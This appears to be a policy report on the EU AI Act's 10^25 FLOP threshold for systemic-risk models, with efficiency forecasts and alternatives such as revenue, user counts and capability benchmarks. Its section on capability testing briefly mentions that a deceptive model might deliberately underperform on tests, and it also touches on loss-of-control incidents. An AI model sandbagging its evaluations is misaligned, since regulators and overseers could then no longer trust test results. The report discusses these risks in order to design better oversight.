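In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmark scores to estimate a rate of about 6× a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. Calculations of this kind measure how much capability rises in a year among models trained with the same compute, then convert that rise into compute using the capability that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Both steps add uncertainty. Suppose capability at constant compute rises by 0.30 units a year. In the Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units on average, and dividing 0.30 by 0.39 gives 0.77 orders of magnitude, or about 6×. Using one family's 0.28 instead gives almost 12×, and using another's 0.46 gives 4.5×, so differences among a handful of Llama models can change the estimate by a factor of more than two.

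The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In December 2025 it estimated "catch-up" progress at 16× to 60× a year, meaning that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls by that factor each year. Catching up is easier than reaching a capability first because the later developer knows that the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can train on the earlier model's answers.

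Estimates also depend on whether researchers compare typical models or the most efficient ones. By Mertens and colleagues' figures, a model one standard deviation better than expected performs as if it had used about four times as much compute. The best of 20 models will on average be nearly two standard deviations better than expected, equivalent to using about 15 times as much compute. Comparing a typical model from one year with the most efficient of 20 from the next would therefore show a gain of about 15× even if methods had not improved.

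| Efficiency gain per year | Compute for the original 10^25 capability after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Catch-up progress is the relevant kind for a regulator who wants to catch a fixed level of capability, because it measures how little compute is needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. But the bottom row is hard to believe, since a single A100 chip running at its rated speed would perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in under two days. A rate of 60× may describe a short period when several improvements arrived together, such as reasoning training and better data, but it is unlikely to last three years.

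Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can afford to run experiments on efficiency at the scale of the largest models, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They ask whether the authorities that enforce the Act could pay for ablation studies, in which researchers retrain a model without one of its improvements to measure how much it contributed. They also judge that compute is still growing faster than efficiency, though they call the measurements very uncertain. Their judgment holds if efficiency improves threefold a year, but not if it improves sixfold.

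Even at the slower rates, it would soon become impractical to keep lowering the threshold to track a fixed capability. At 3× a year, the threshold for systemic risk would after three years be less than four times the 10^23 that the European Commission treats as the sign of a general-purpose model. At 6× a year, it would be below 10^23, and nearly every general-purpose model would count as a systemic-risk model. Most of these would be older or less efficient models that never had the capability. Erben and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold might need a date attached, so that it applied only to models developed after efficiency had improved. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other regulatory tools for capabilities that spread to smaller models.

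### How many models will exceed 10^25

The upward drift is easier to quantify because doing so only requires counting training runs. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028.

Kumar and Manning started from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which has compute estimates for about 450 models released between 2010 and 2024. The database includes a model if it is highly cited, cost over $1 million to train, has over a million monthly users, set a record on a recognised test, or has clear historical importance. They fitted their method to the 296 models from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because Epoch adds models some months after release, so the most recent year is always incomplete.

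They forecast the total compute available for AI and divided it among models, rather than extending the count directly. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast based on chip production and data-centre construction put growth in all AI compute at 3.4-fold a year. They gave the second figure three times the weight of the first, for a combined growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and running models for users.

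Next they needed the size of the largest run. Its share of all training compute had ranged from 15% in 2022 to 46% in 2020, so they let it vary between roughly 5% and 50%. A smaller share leaves room for more models of that size. If the largest run takes half of the total, at most two developers can train a model that big, but if it takes 5%, up to 20 can.

Finally, they split the total compute among models of different sizes. In 2023 about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra, and most of the rest went to models in the next factor of ten down. The pattern had been similar in earlier years, so they assumed it would continue. They then drew models at random from each size range until the compute assigned to that range ran out, and repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times.

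The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in parentheses. The first two columns of figures are running totals, and the last counts only models released in that year.

| Year | Above 10^25, total by year's end | Above 10^26, total by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 31 (23–39) |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
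| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of new models that pass 10^25 FLOP grows each year, with median estimates of 22 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. If the threshold is meant to capture only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, then 14 of the 22 models in 2025 are targets and roughly a third are wrongly included. In 2028, only 15 of the 48 are targets, so this inclusion error rises to roughly two thirds. The same will happen a few years later at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws.

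The forecast has passed some easy tests. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 to 2023, its 90% intervals contained every count they checked. For example, there were 54 models above 10^23 by the end of 2023, and the interval ran from 36 to 128. But they had fitted the method to those same years, and a count is unlikely to fall outside intervals that wide. Their figure of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 is close to Epoch's count of 24, but they had entered the true size of that year's largest model by hand.

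Epoch's April 2025 count is a slightly better check. It was about 30 models, including six from the previous two months. At three new models a month, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, which is above the median forecast of 45 but inside the interval. This projection extends a short burst of releases and doesn't test the forecast for 2028. A proper test requires Epoch's counts for later years, which will be less certain as developers become more secretive about compute.

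The number of models above 10^25 also differs from the number the EU has to supervise. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's number could be lower because some models are available only outside the EU, image and video generators may not count as general-purpose, and developers might keep a model off the European market to avoid the duties. It could be higher because companies that modify existing models may become providers themselves, and because the database misses some models. Kumar and Manning think it misses few near the frontier, since a training run that large nearly always meets at least one of the database's inclusion criteria.

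Forecasts depend heavily on the method. Erben and colleagues also used Epoch's data to project the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their intervals range from 25 to 2,007 models. Kumar and Manning's narrower range comes from their assumptions about total compute and how developers divide it. If those assumptions are wrong, the true number could easily fall outside that range.

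### Tying the threshold to the largest run

Because the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps rising, some researchers have proposed a threshold that moves with the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator notes the largest training run to date, and for the next three months the rule covers any new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If somebody then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 for the following period.

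Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, and suggest that regulators may find this stability attractive. Much of it is built into the method, however. Let *L* be the largest run and *T* the year's total training compute. Models within a factor of ten of *L* receive about 90% of *T*. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they average 0.39 × *L*, so their number is about

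0.9 × *T* / (0.39 × *L*) = 2.3 / (*L* / *T*).

If the largest run takes 16% of the total, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, this gives 14 or 15 models. The result depends only on the largest run's share, and they drew that share from the same range for every year from 2025 on, so their method creates no upward or downward trend in the count over those years. The recorded count was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their figure for 2024 is 31, because the largest run stopped growing that year while other developers caught up.

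A moving threshold also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25, while the estimate that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5 would put it at 4 × 10^26. A model trained with 10^26 would be covered under the first threshold but not the second.

Erben and colleagues add that developers couldn't plan for a threshold that depends on what their competitors do, and that leading companies might time their disclosures to move it. One company could train an enormous model and raise the threshold enough to exempt many of its rivals' models, or its own smaller ones, from the duties. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the general trend in frontier training compute instead, which would make it less sensitive to one run. Neither version would cover a model that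 reaches the frontier through better methods rather than more compute.

### The dispute over the EU's figure

Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26, reviewed twice a year. Their study is external advice, not the Commission's position. They wanted to exclude earlier generations of models and let the people available to examine models concentrate on the few that might do something new. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it doubles in about six months, so each review would have to set a threshold that still works after the compute used in the largest runs has doubled. Since training takes two to six months, they would also publish the likely range of future thresholds so that the rules don't change unexpectedly during a run.

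Another of their reasons is that society adapts. A model that could help criminals in its first year may be less dangerous later, once defenders have better tools and have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. This is the best answer to the objection that a dangerous model stays dangerous when it loses its rank, but it needs evidence that the defences have improved. In an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, backers including three civil-society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that systemic risk rose sharply in 2026, as the latest models acquired dangerous abilities to attack computer systems. They also want the EU to verify what providers declare about their compute.

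Staffing is the most practical argument for a higher threshold. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 with an evaluation unit of 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2026, about two for each member of the unit, compared with 24 above 10^26. But with a higher threshold, the Commission would also have to find the dangerous models that no longer notify it and build a case for designating each one. Erben and colleagues say the threshold needn't be perfect because the Commission has the power to designate models, but this is true only if staff have time to use that power. As an alternative to raising the threshold, Kumar and Manning mention hiring more staff and making the duties lighter for less risky models.

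The size of the proposed increase is also open to question. In April 2025 only two publicly available models exceeded 10^26, fewer than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to cover. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold of 10^26 would cover the right number during 2026 and too many again by 2027. If the aim is to cover a fixed number of the largest models, a single tenfold increase is a poor substitute for regular reviews.

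The strongest argument against raising the threshold at all is that it already misses models such as DeepSeek's R1, which would be a factor of about 25 below 10^26. Erben and colleagues accept that compute thresholds would fail if developers kept improving existing models with additional training that uses little compute, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the statement in their own summary that the link between the main training run and capability has weakened, and with Epoch AI's evidence on reasoning models. If the link keeps weakening, a higher threshold will prevent some unnecessary notifications but miss more of the models that matter.

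Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, an article for the news service MLex, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Support for changing the threshold isn't limited to people who want less regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about the technology's dangers, was among the experts who supported a revision combined with a way for providers to rebut the classification.

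The European Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole text. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says an update would aim to keep singling out the most advanced models. This defines the target by how models rank against each other, which favours raising the threshold. In July 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states in September on how it would update the threshold, and it preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

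Progress since then has been slow. The Commission included a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to MLex's account of an internal note, cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which it needs to designate models below the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though people expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

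The consolidated Act of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25, and no change has been confirmed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, describes the first enforcement actions, requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents, and the panel's plans for work on evaluations and several kinds of risk. It mentions neither a new threshold nor the designation of any model. An anonymous website claims that the Commission designated a model in May 2026, but no known Commission announcement confirms this. The Commission appointed the panel only in June, so a designation in May could not have followed one of the panel's alerts.

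## Expert reviews and the measures proposed instead of compute

Any new figure the Commission adopts would still be a count of operations. Since 2024, several groups of experts have asked whether lawmakers should measure something else. They largely agree that compute is a crude proxy for danger, but their recommendations differ, partly because they want thresholds to serve different purposes.

### Three positions on compute

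Heim and Koessler defend compute by comparing it with the alternatives. Some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft, have to be in place while the developer is still training it, so a first filter has to work before the model exists, which rules out measures that depend on the finished model or its users. They add that a crude measure should trigger light duties, and a more precise one should decide the heavier ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly carries out a thorough risk assessment only when a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration.

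Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was far more sceptical in her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on the essay, contrasts compute thresholds with ones that work well because the measure has a clear and well-documented relation to the harm, such as the birth weight below which a baby counts as underweight. Better data and later training can raise a model's capability without a matching rise in compute, and the harm also depends on how people use the model.

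Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, not training compute. Cohere points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. But a small model can take more compute than a larger one if its developer trains it on enough text. DeepSeek-V3's results against Llama 3.1 405B support Hooker's point much better, because the compute used to train both models is known. Cohere also develops models, so it has a stake in which ones the law covers.

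California's governor asked a group of academics for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that training compute "should not be used alone" and that, if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as a first screen that takes little effort. Heim and Koessler, who propose a similar filter, are much more enthusiastic about compute. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Those who discussed compute disagreed about whether to keep it, but all acknowledged that it has significant flaws. The final version is more critical of compute than the draft.

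Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to choose a threshold based on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to spare start-ups, a threshold on headcount or revenue may be appropriate. A law against misuse could use test results, and a law about large-scale disruption could use a measure of the model's impact, such as its number of users.

### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

One factual dispute is about how much training after the main run can add to a model's capability. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in the main run. They reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, but that such improvements could raise capability as much as training with 5 to 20 times more compute would. They thought a model was unlikely to jump ahead several generations this way, and they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually,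 if at all.

The reasoning models that appeared soon afterwards fit Hooker's account better. R1-Zero, for example, became far better at competition mathematics after extra training that used only about a fifth of the compute used to train its base model. Heim and Koessler can still reply that some of these methods work better on larger models. If every developer uses them, the ranking of models by capability may stay the same, and a filter for the most advanced models needs little more than a stable ranking.

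Experts also disagree about whether compute or test results are easier to verify. Heim and Koessler rate compute as easy to verify, because companies that rent out chips can see how much a customer used without seeing the model. They consider test results harder to verify. Bommasani and colleagues lean the other way, since anyone with access to a model can rerun a test, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. Which is easier probably depends on the developer. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a start-up used on rented chips, but a developer that trains in its own data centre has no cloud provider to do this. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that a law can fail if companies alone decide whether it covers them, and cite an earlier AI law in New York as an example.

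More evidence could settle both of these points, but not what a threshold is for. Hooker's objection counts most against using a compute threshold to decide how dangerous a model is and what its developer must do about it. Heim and Koessler don't want compute used that way either. Cohere also worries that compute thresholds will draw people who work on safety away from harms that are already happening, whereas Heim and Koessler are mainly concerned with large-scale harm from advanced models. People who weigh those harms differently will want different thresholds even if they agree on all the data.

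### What a filter can and cannot fix

The filter argument is a good answer to inclusion error. If crossing the line costs a developer little, including a harmless model does little damage. Cheap tests also justify a lower line. In the earlier example, a $1 million test that prevented $10 million of harm from a dangerous model was worth running on any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. A $20,000 test that prevented the same harm would be worth running if that chance were above 0.2%.

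Exclusion error is harder to fix because the second test is never applied to models that the first one leaves out. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for future improvements in later training with a roughly tenfold safety margin. This would lower the EU's threshold to 10^24, which would have covered both DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but also many ordinary models.

Such a low threshold makes sense only if it triggers light duties, but the AI Act uses 10^25 for every duty, from notification to risk reduction. This makes inclusion burdensome, which gives companies and governments a reason to press for a higher threshold. A higher threshold would exclude more of the dangerous models. Heim and Koessler wanted the Act's codes of practice to match the required safeguards to test results. A separate, lower threshold for notification and a few quick tests would follow the same logic.

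### Revenue and spending

Revenue is only loosely related to dangerous capability, but it is easy to establish. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts a training run, and auditors can check the figure. The American state laws count affiliates' revenue, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by shifting income to a sister company. As the AI market grows, more developers will pass $500 million whether or not their models become more dangerous.

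Bommasani and colleagues caution against general measures of company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be fairly small by headcount, and DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model. A size test can also cover large firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. Three months after this advice, California's legislators used revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. The revenue test is compatible with the advice if its purpose is to spare small firms, but it does not identify dangerous models.

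Spending on training is much closer to compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024 and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip. However, the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a threshold of $100 million would correspond to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and 5.7 × 10^26 just over four years later. In compute terms, the threshold would rise by about 39% a year without any decision by lawmakers. That is much too slow to keep up with the largest training runs, while a law that targets a fixed level of capability would need the threshold to fall.

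Two developers can pay very different prices for the same training run if, for example, one gets a discount or owns its chips. Bommasani and colleagues find monetary cost hard to calibrate across developers and think compute may still be the best cost measure.

### Number of users

The Joint Research Centre (2025) presented a collection of outside studies in October 2025, several of which propose criteria to use alongside compute. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's reach, which it defines as the number of people who interact with the model directly.

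Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. Suppose a chatbot slightly favours one side in political questions and changes the mind of one user in a thousand. With 100 users it will probably change nobody's mind, but with 50 million it will change 50,000. A model doesn't have to be advanced to do this. They think such harms are less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models, but almost certainly happening already.

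User numbers therefore track a different danger from the one compute thresholds are meant to catch. Adding them to a law lets the law cover another danger but doesn't correct the errors that come from using compute. A model that could help somebody build a weapon may have 50 users, or none outside the company that built it. Heim and Koessler make a similar point about models that criminals steal before release.

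A provider learns its user numbers only after release. Röttger and colleagues propose that providers above a certain size report these numbers to the authorities every month. But the developer of a downloadable model may not know how many people use it. A provider could also spread its users over several versions of a model, unless the law counts them together. As more people use AI, a fixed user threshold will cover more models, so Heim and Koessler expect user thresholds to need more frequent updates than compute thresholds.

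### Measuring general capability directly

A regulator could also adjust compute for better methods. If a model took 10^24 operations to train but performs as well as one that would have taken 4 × 10^24 with older methods, its *effective compute* is 4 × 10^24. Calculating this requires measuring the model's performance, so effective compute lacks the main advantage of raw compute, which is that regulators can use it before training. Heim and Koessler find the idea promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

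*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) uses only test scores, not compute, and applies the method of Ruan and colleagues. Its worked example covers 33 models and four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and HumanEval (a set of programming problems).

They first standardise each benchmark's scores by subtracting the models' average and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts easy and hard tests on the same scale. The 33 models averaged about 39% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so a score of 66% for OpenAI's o3-mini becomes 1.8 and a score of 44% for GPT-4o becomes 0.3.

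Next they calculate the first principal component, the weighted sum of the four standardised scores that varies the most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. If models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, all the weights are positive and the sum can serve as a measure of general capability. In the example, the first component accounted for 69% of the variation, less than in Ruan and colleagues' larger study, and the four weights were almost equal.

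The weights can be converted into coefficients for the raw scores, which run from 0 to 1. The coefficient is 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH Level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. To get a model's combined score, the regulator multiplies each raw score by its coefficient, adds the four results and subtracts 5.25.

GPQA Diamond has the largest coefficient because its scores are the least spread out, so each percentage point means more.

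Finally, the regulator chooses a reference model, and every model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example. Its score is 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25, or about 0.98 with these rounded coefficients and 0.99 with the exact ones.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
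| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

Nine of the 33 models reach the line, including GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 is above it and Llama 3.1 405B is below it, the reverse of their positions under the EU's compute threshold. Test scores come much closer than compute to ranking models by capability, as the Act's definition requires.

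They are only as reliable as the testing, though. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and in these tests it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. It therefore finished third from last, although it had come close to o1 in DeepSeek's own tests. In the same data, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73% on MATH Level 5, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 57%. Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing scores statistically, and Llama's may be one of them. They call the example a proof of concept with many known failures.

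They also tested how stable the ranking is. After they added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to every score, about 96% of all pairs of models stayed in the same order. Dropping any one of the benchmarks had about the same effect. But models close to the threshold can still be misclassified even if the ranking is stable. Mistral Large fell short by 0.05, and an extra 1.6 points on GPQA Diamond would have closed that gap. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the models at the top are the dangerous ones.

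### How the benchmark measure ages

A model with perfect marks on all four tests would get a combined score of 4.90. By the end of January 2025, about eight months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, o3-mini had closed more than half the gap between GPT-4o's score and that maximum. It had almost nothing left to gain on MATH Level 5 and HumanEval. About nine tenths of the improvement still possible was on the other two tests, and part of that may be out of reach because some GPQA questions may have wrong answer keys or no answer.

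Hobbhahn and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. None of the four benchmarks met that strict definition in their data, but they thought HumanEval might no longer distinguish the leading models by May 2025. By July they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. The best models have improved much since then, so these four benchmarks probably do little to distinguish them now.

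Harder tests also become less useful over time. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose adding 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and part of MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

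The proposed remedy is to replace saturated benchmarks and reset the reference model every six months. After each change, the regulator would have to retest older models to compare them with new ones. A reference that rises over time works if the rule targets models by rank, but the method then no longer tracks a fixed level of danger. A compute threshold tied to the largest training run would have the same limitation.

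The tests themselves are cheap. As a rough guide, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one person more than three days. They would also stop testing any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, which in their example would leave 14 of the 33 models for further tests. This first filter would miss a model with poor general knowledge but excellent hacking skills.

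A provider might make its model do badly on the tests on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose banning training on the test questions and using the regulator's result if it is better than the provider's with the same method. They also expect low scores to damage a provider's reputation, though this deters a company less if it can impress customers with other tests.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

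A high general score doesn't show that a model can help with an attack, so *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining general benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which test for particular kinds of harm. Of the measures discussed here that produce a score, safety benchmarks come closest to what the thresholds are meant to measure. Vanschoren describes the tests for cyberattacks as quite mature and those for harmful manipulation and loss of control as being at an early stage. Researchers are still developing tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One survey lists 144 sets of safety tests, but many are narrow, and some rely on AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

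Safety tests can measure whether a model is capable of something harmful, such as planning an attack, or whether it refuses when a user asks for help with it. A highly capable model with good safeguards could pass the second kind of test, but somebody who downloads it may be able to remove the safeguards. Since the EU's classification concerns what a model could do without safeguards, a low rate of harmful answers is poor evidence that a model belongs below the threshold.

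Vanschoren proposes two tiers of testing to save money. All general-purpose models would take cheap capability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, showed a warning sign or were intended for a high-risk field would go on to the full safety tests. But he also argues that safety tests are necessary because a model behind the frontier can still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear weapon. The first tier could miss such a model because the quick check doesn't cover either danger.

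Evaluators can't run these tests until a model is at least partly trained. They also struggle to prove that a capability is absent, because slightly rewording a question can change the result. Heim and Koessler add that a company could choose favourable tests, and that a deceptive model might underperform deliberately. Outsiders can repeat a test only if they have access to the model and know enough about the subject. Bommasani and colleagues find such tests promising but say it is still unclear which ones are trustworthy enough for a legal threshold.

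Tests of dangerous capabilities can also become too easy. Vanschoren lists METR's measure of task length among the tests for loss of control. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and one model had already reached that level by then.

### Designation and combinations

Case-by-case designation is the most flexible option because a regulator can use whatever evidence fits the model, including all of these measures. Bommasani and colleagues point to the EU's list of criteria and its scientific panel as a way to catch models that fixed thresholds miss. But designation gives developers less legal certainty. Heim and Koessler note that the Act doesn't define what counts as an impact "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, so a developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate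 its model.

The Commission also has to choose which models to examine. In the earlier example, 200 models at a tenth of the compute threshold included about 11 that matched a typical model at the threshold. A team with time to examine 20 of the 200 would find about one of the 11 if it chose at random, but probably most of them if it chose the models with the best benchmark scores. Benchmarks may be more useful for making this choice than as a replacement for compute, because a mistake in the scores would then affect only which models the staff examine first.

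The effect of combining measures depends on whether a model has to meet all of them or just one. Suppose a compute threshold catches 80% of dangerous models and a threshold for developer revenue catches 70%. If the two are unrelated, a rule that requires both catches 56%, and a rule that accepts either catches 94% but also includes far more harmless models. In practice the two overlap because companies with high revenue can afford larger training runs, and this brings both figures closer to those for a single threshold.

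Heim and Koessler favour using capability tests alongside compute to catch the most capable models, and user numbers to catch the most widely used ones. As with the indicator score for large banks, extra measures help only if they track something that makes the bank or model dangerous. Capability tests do, but revenue mainly shows whether a developer can afford to comply.

Heim and Koessler also compared 11 measures in a first-pass ranking, based on judgement rather than data. The table below is also based largely on judgement. In its last column, "none" means that no known study has measured how often a threshold based on that measure misclassifies AI models.

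| Measure | Closeness to dangerous capability | When known | Who can check it | Main way to distort it | How it ages | Validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Moderate across a wide range, weak near the line | Before training | Cloud companies, if the developer rents its chips | Leave operations out of the count | Fast, in both directions | Correlation with test scores; none for danger |
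| Developer's revenue | Very weak | Before training | Auditors | Delay or move income | More firms pass as the market grows | None |
| Spending on training | Weaker than compute | Roughly, before training | Auditors | Discounts and internal prices | Buys more compute each year | None |
| Number of users | Weak; closer to harm from bias | After release | Regulator, from providers' reports | Split users between versions | More models pass as AI use grows | None |
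| General benchmarks | Fairly close | After training | Anyone with access to the model | Underperform, or test badly | Very fast, as tests saturate | Stability of the ranking; none for danger |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Closest | After training | Experts with access to the model | Choose easy tests, or underperform | Fast, as tests become too easy | None |
| Case-by-case designation | Potentially very close | Usually after release | The regulator itself | Withhold evidence | Slowly, if staff keep up | None; no confirmed designation |
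| Compute line, then capability tests | Close above the line, no better below it | In two steps | As for each part | Stay below the compute line | As for each part | None for the combination |
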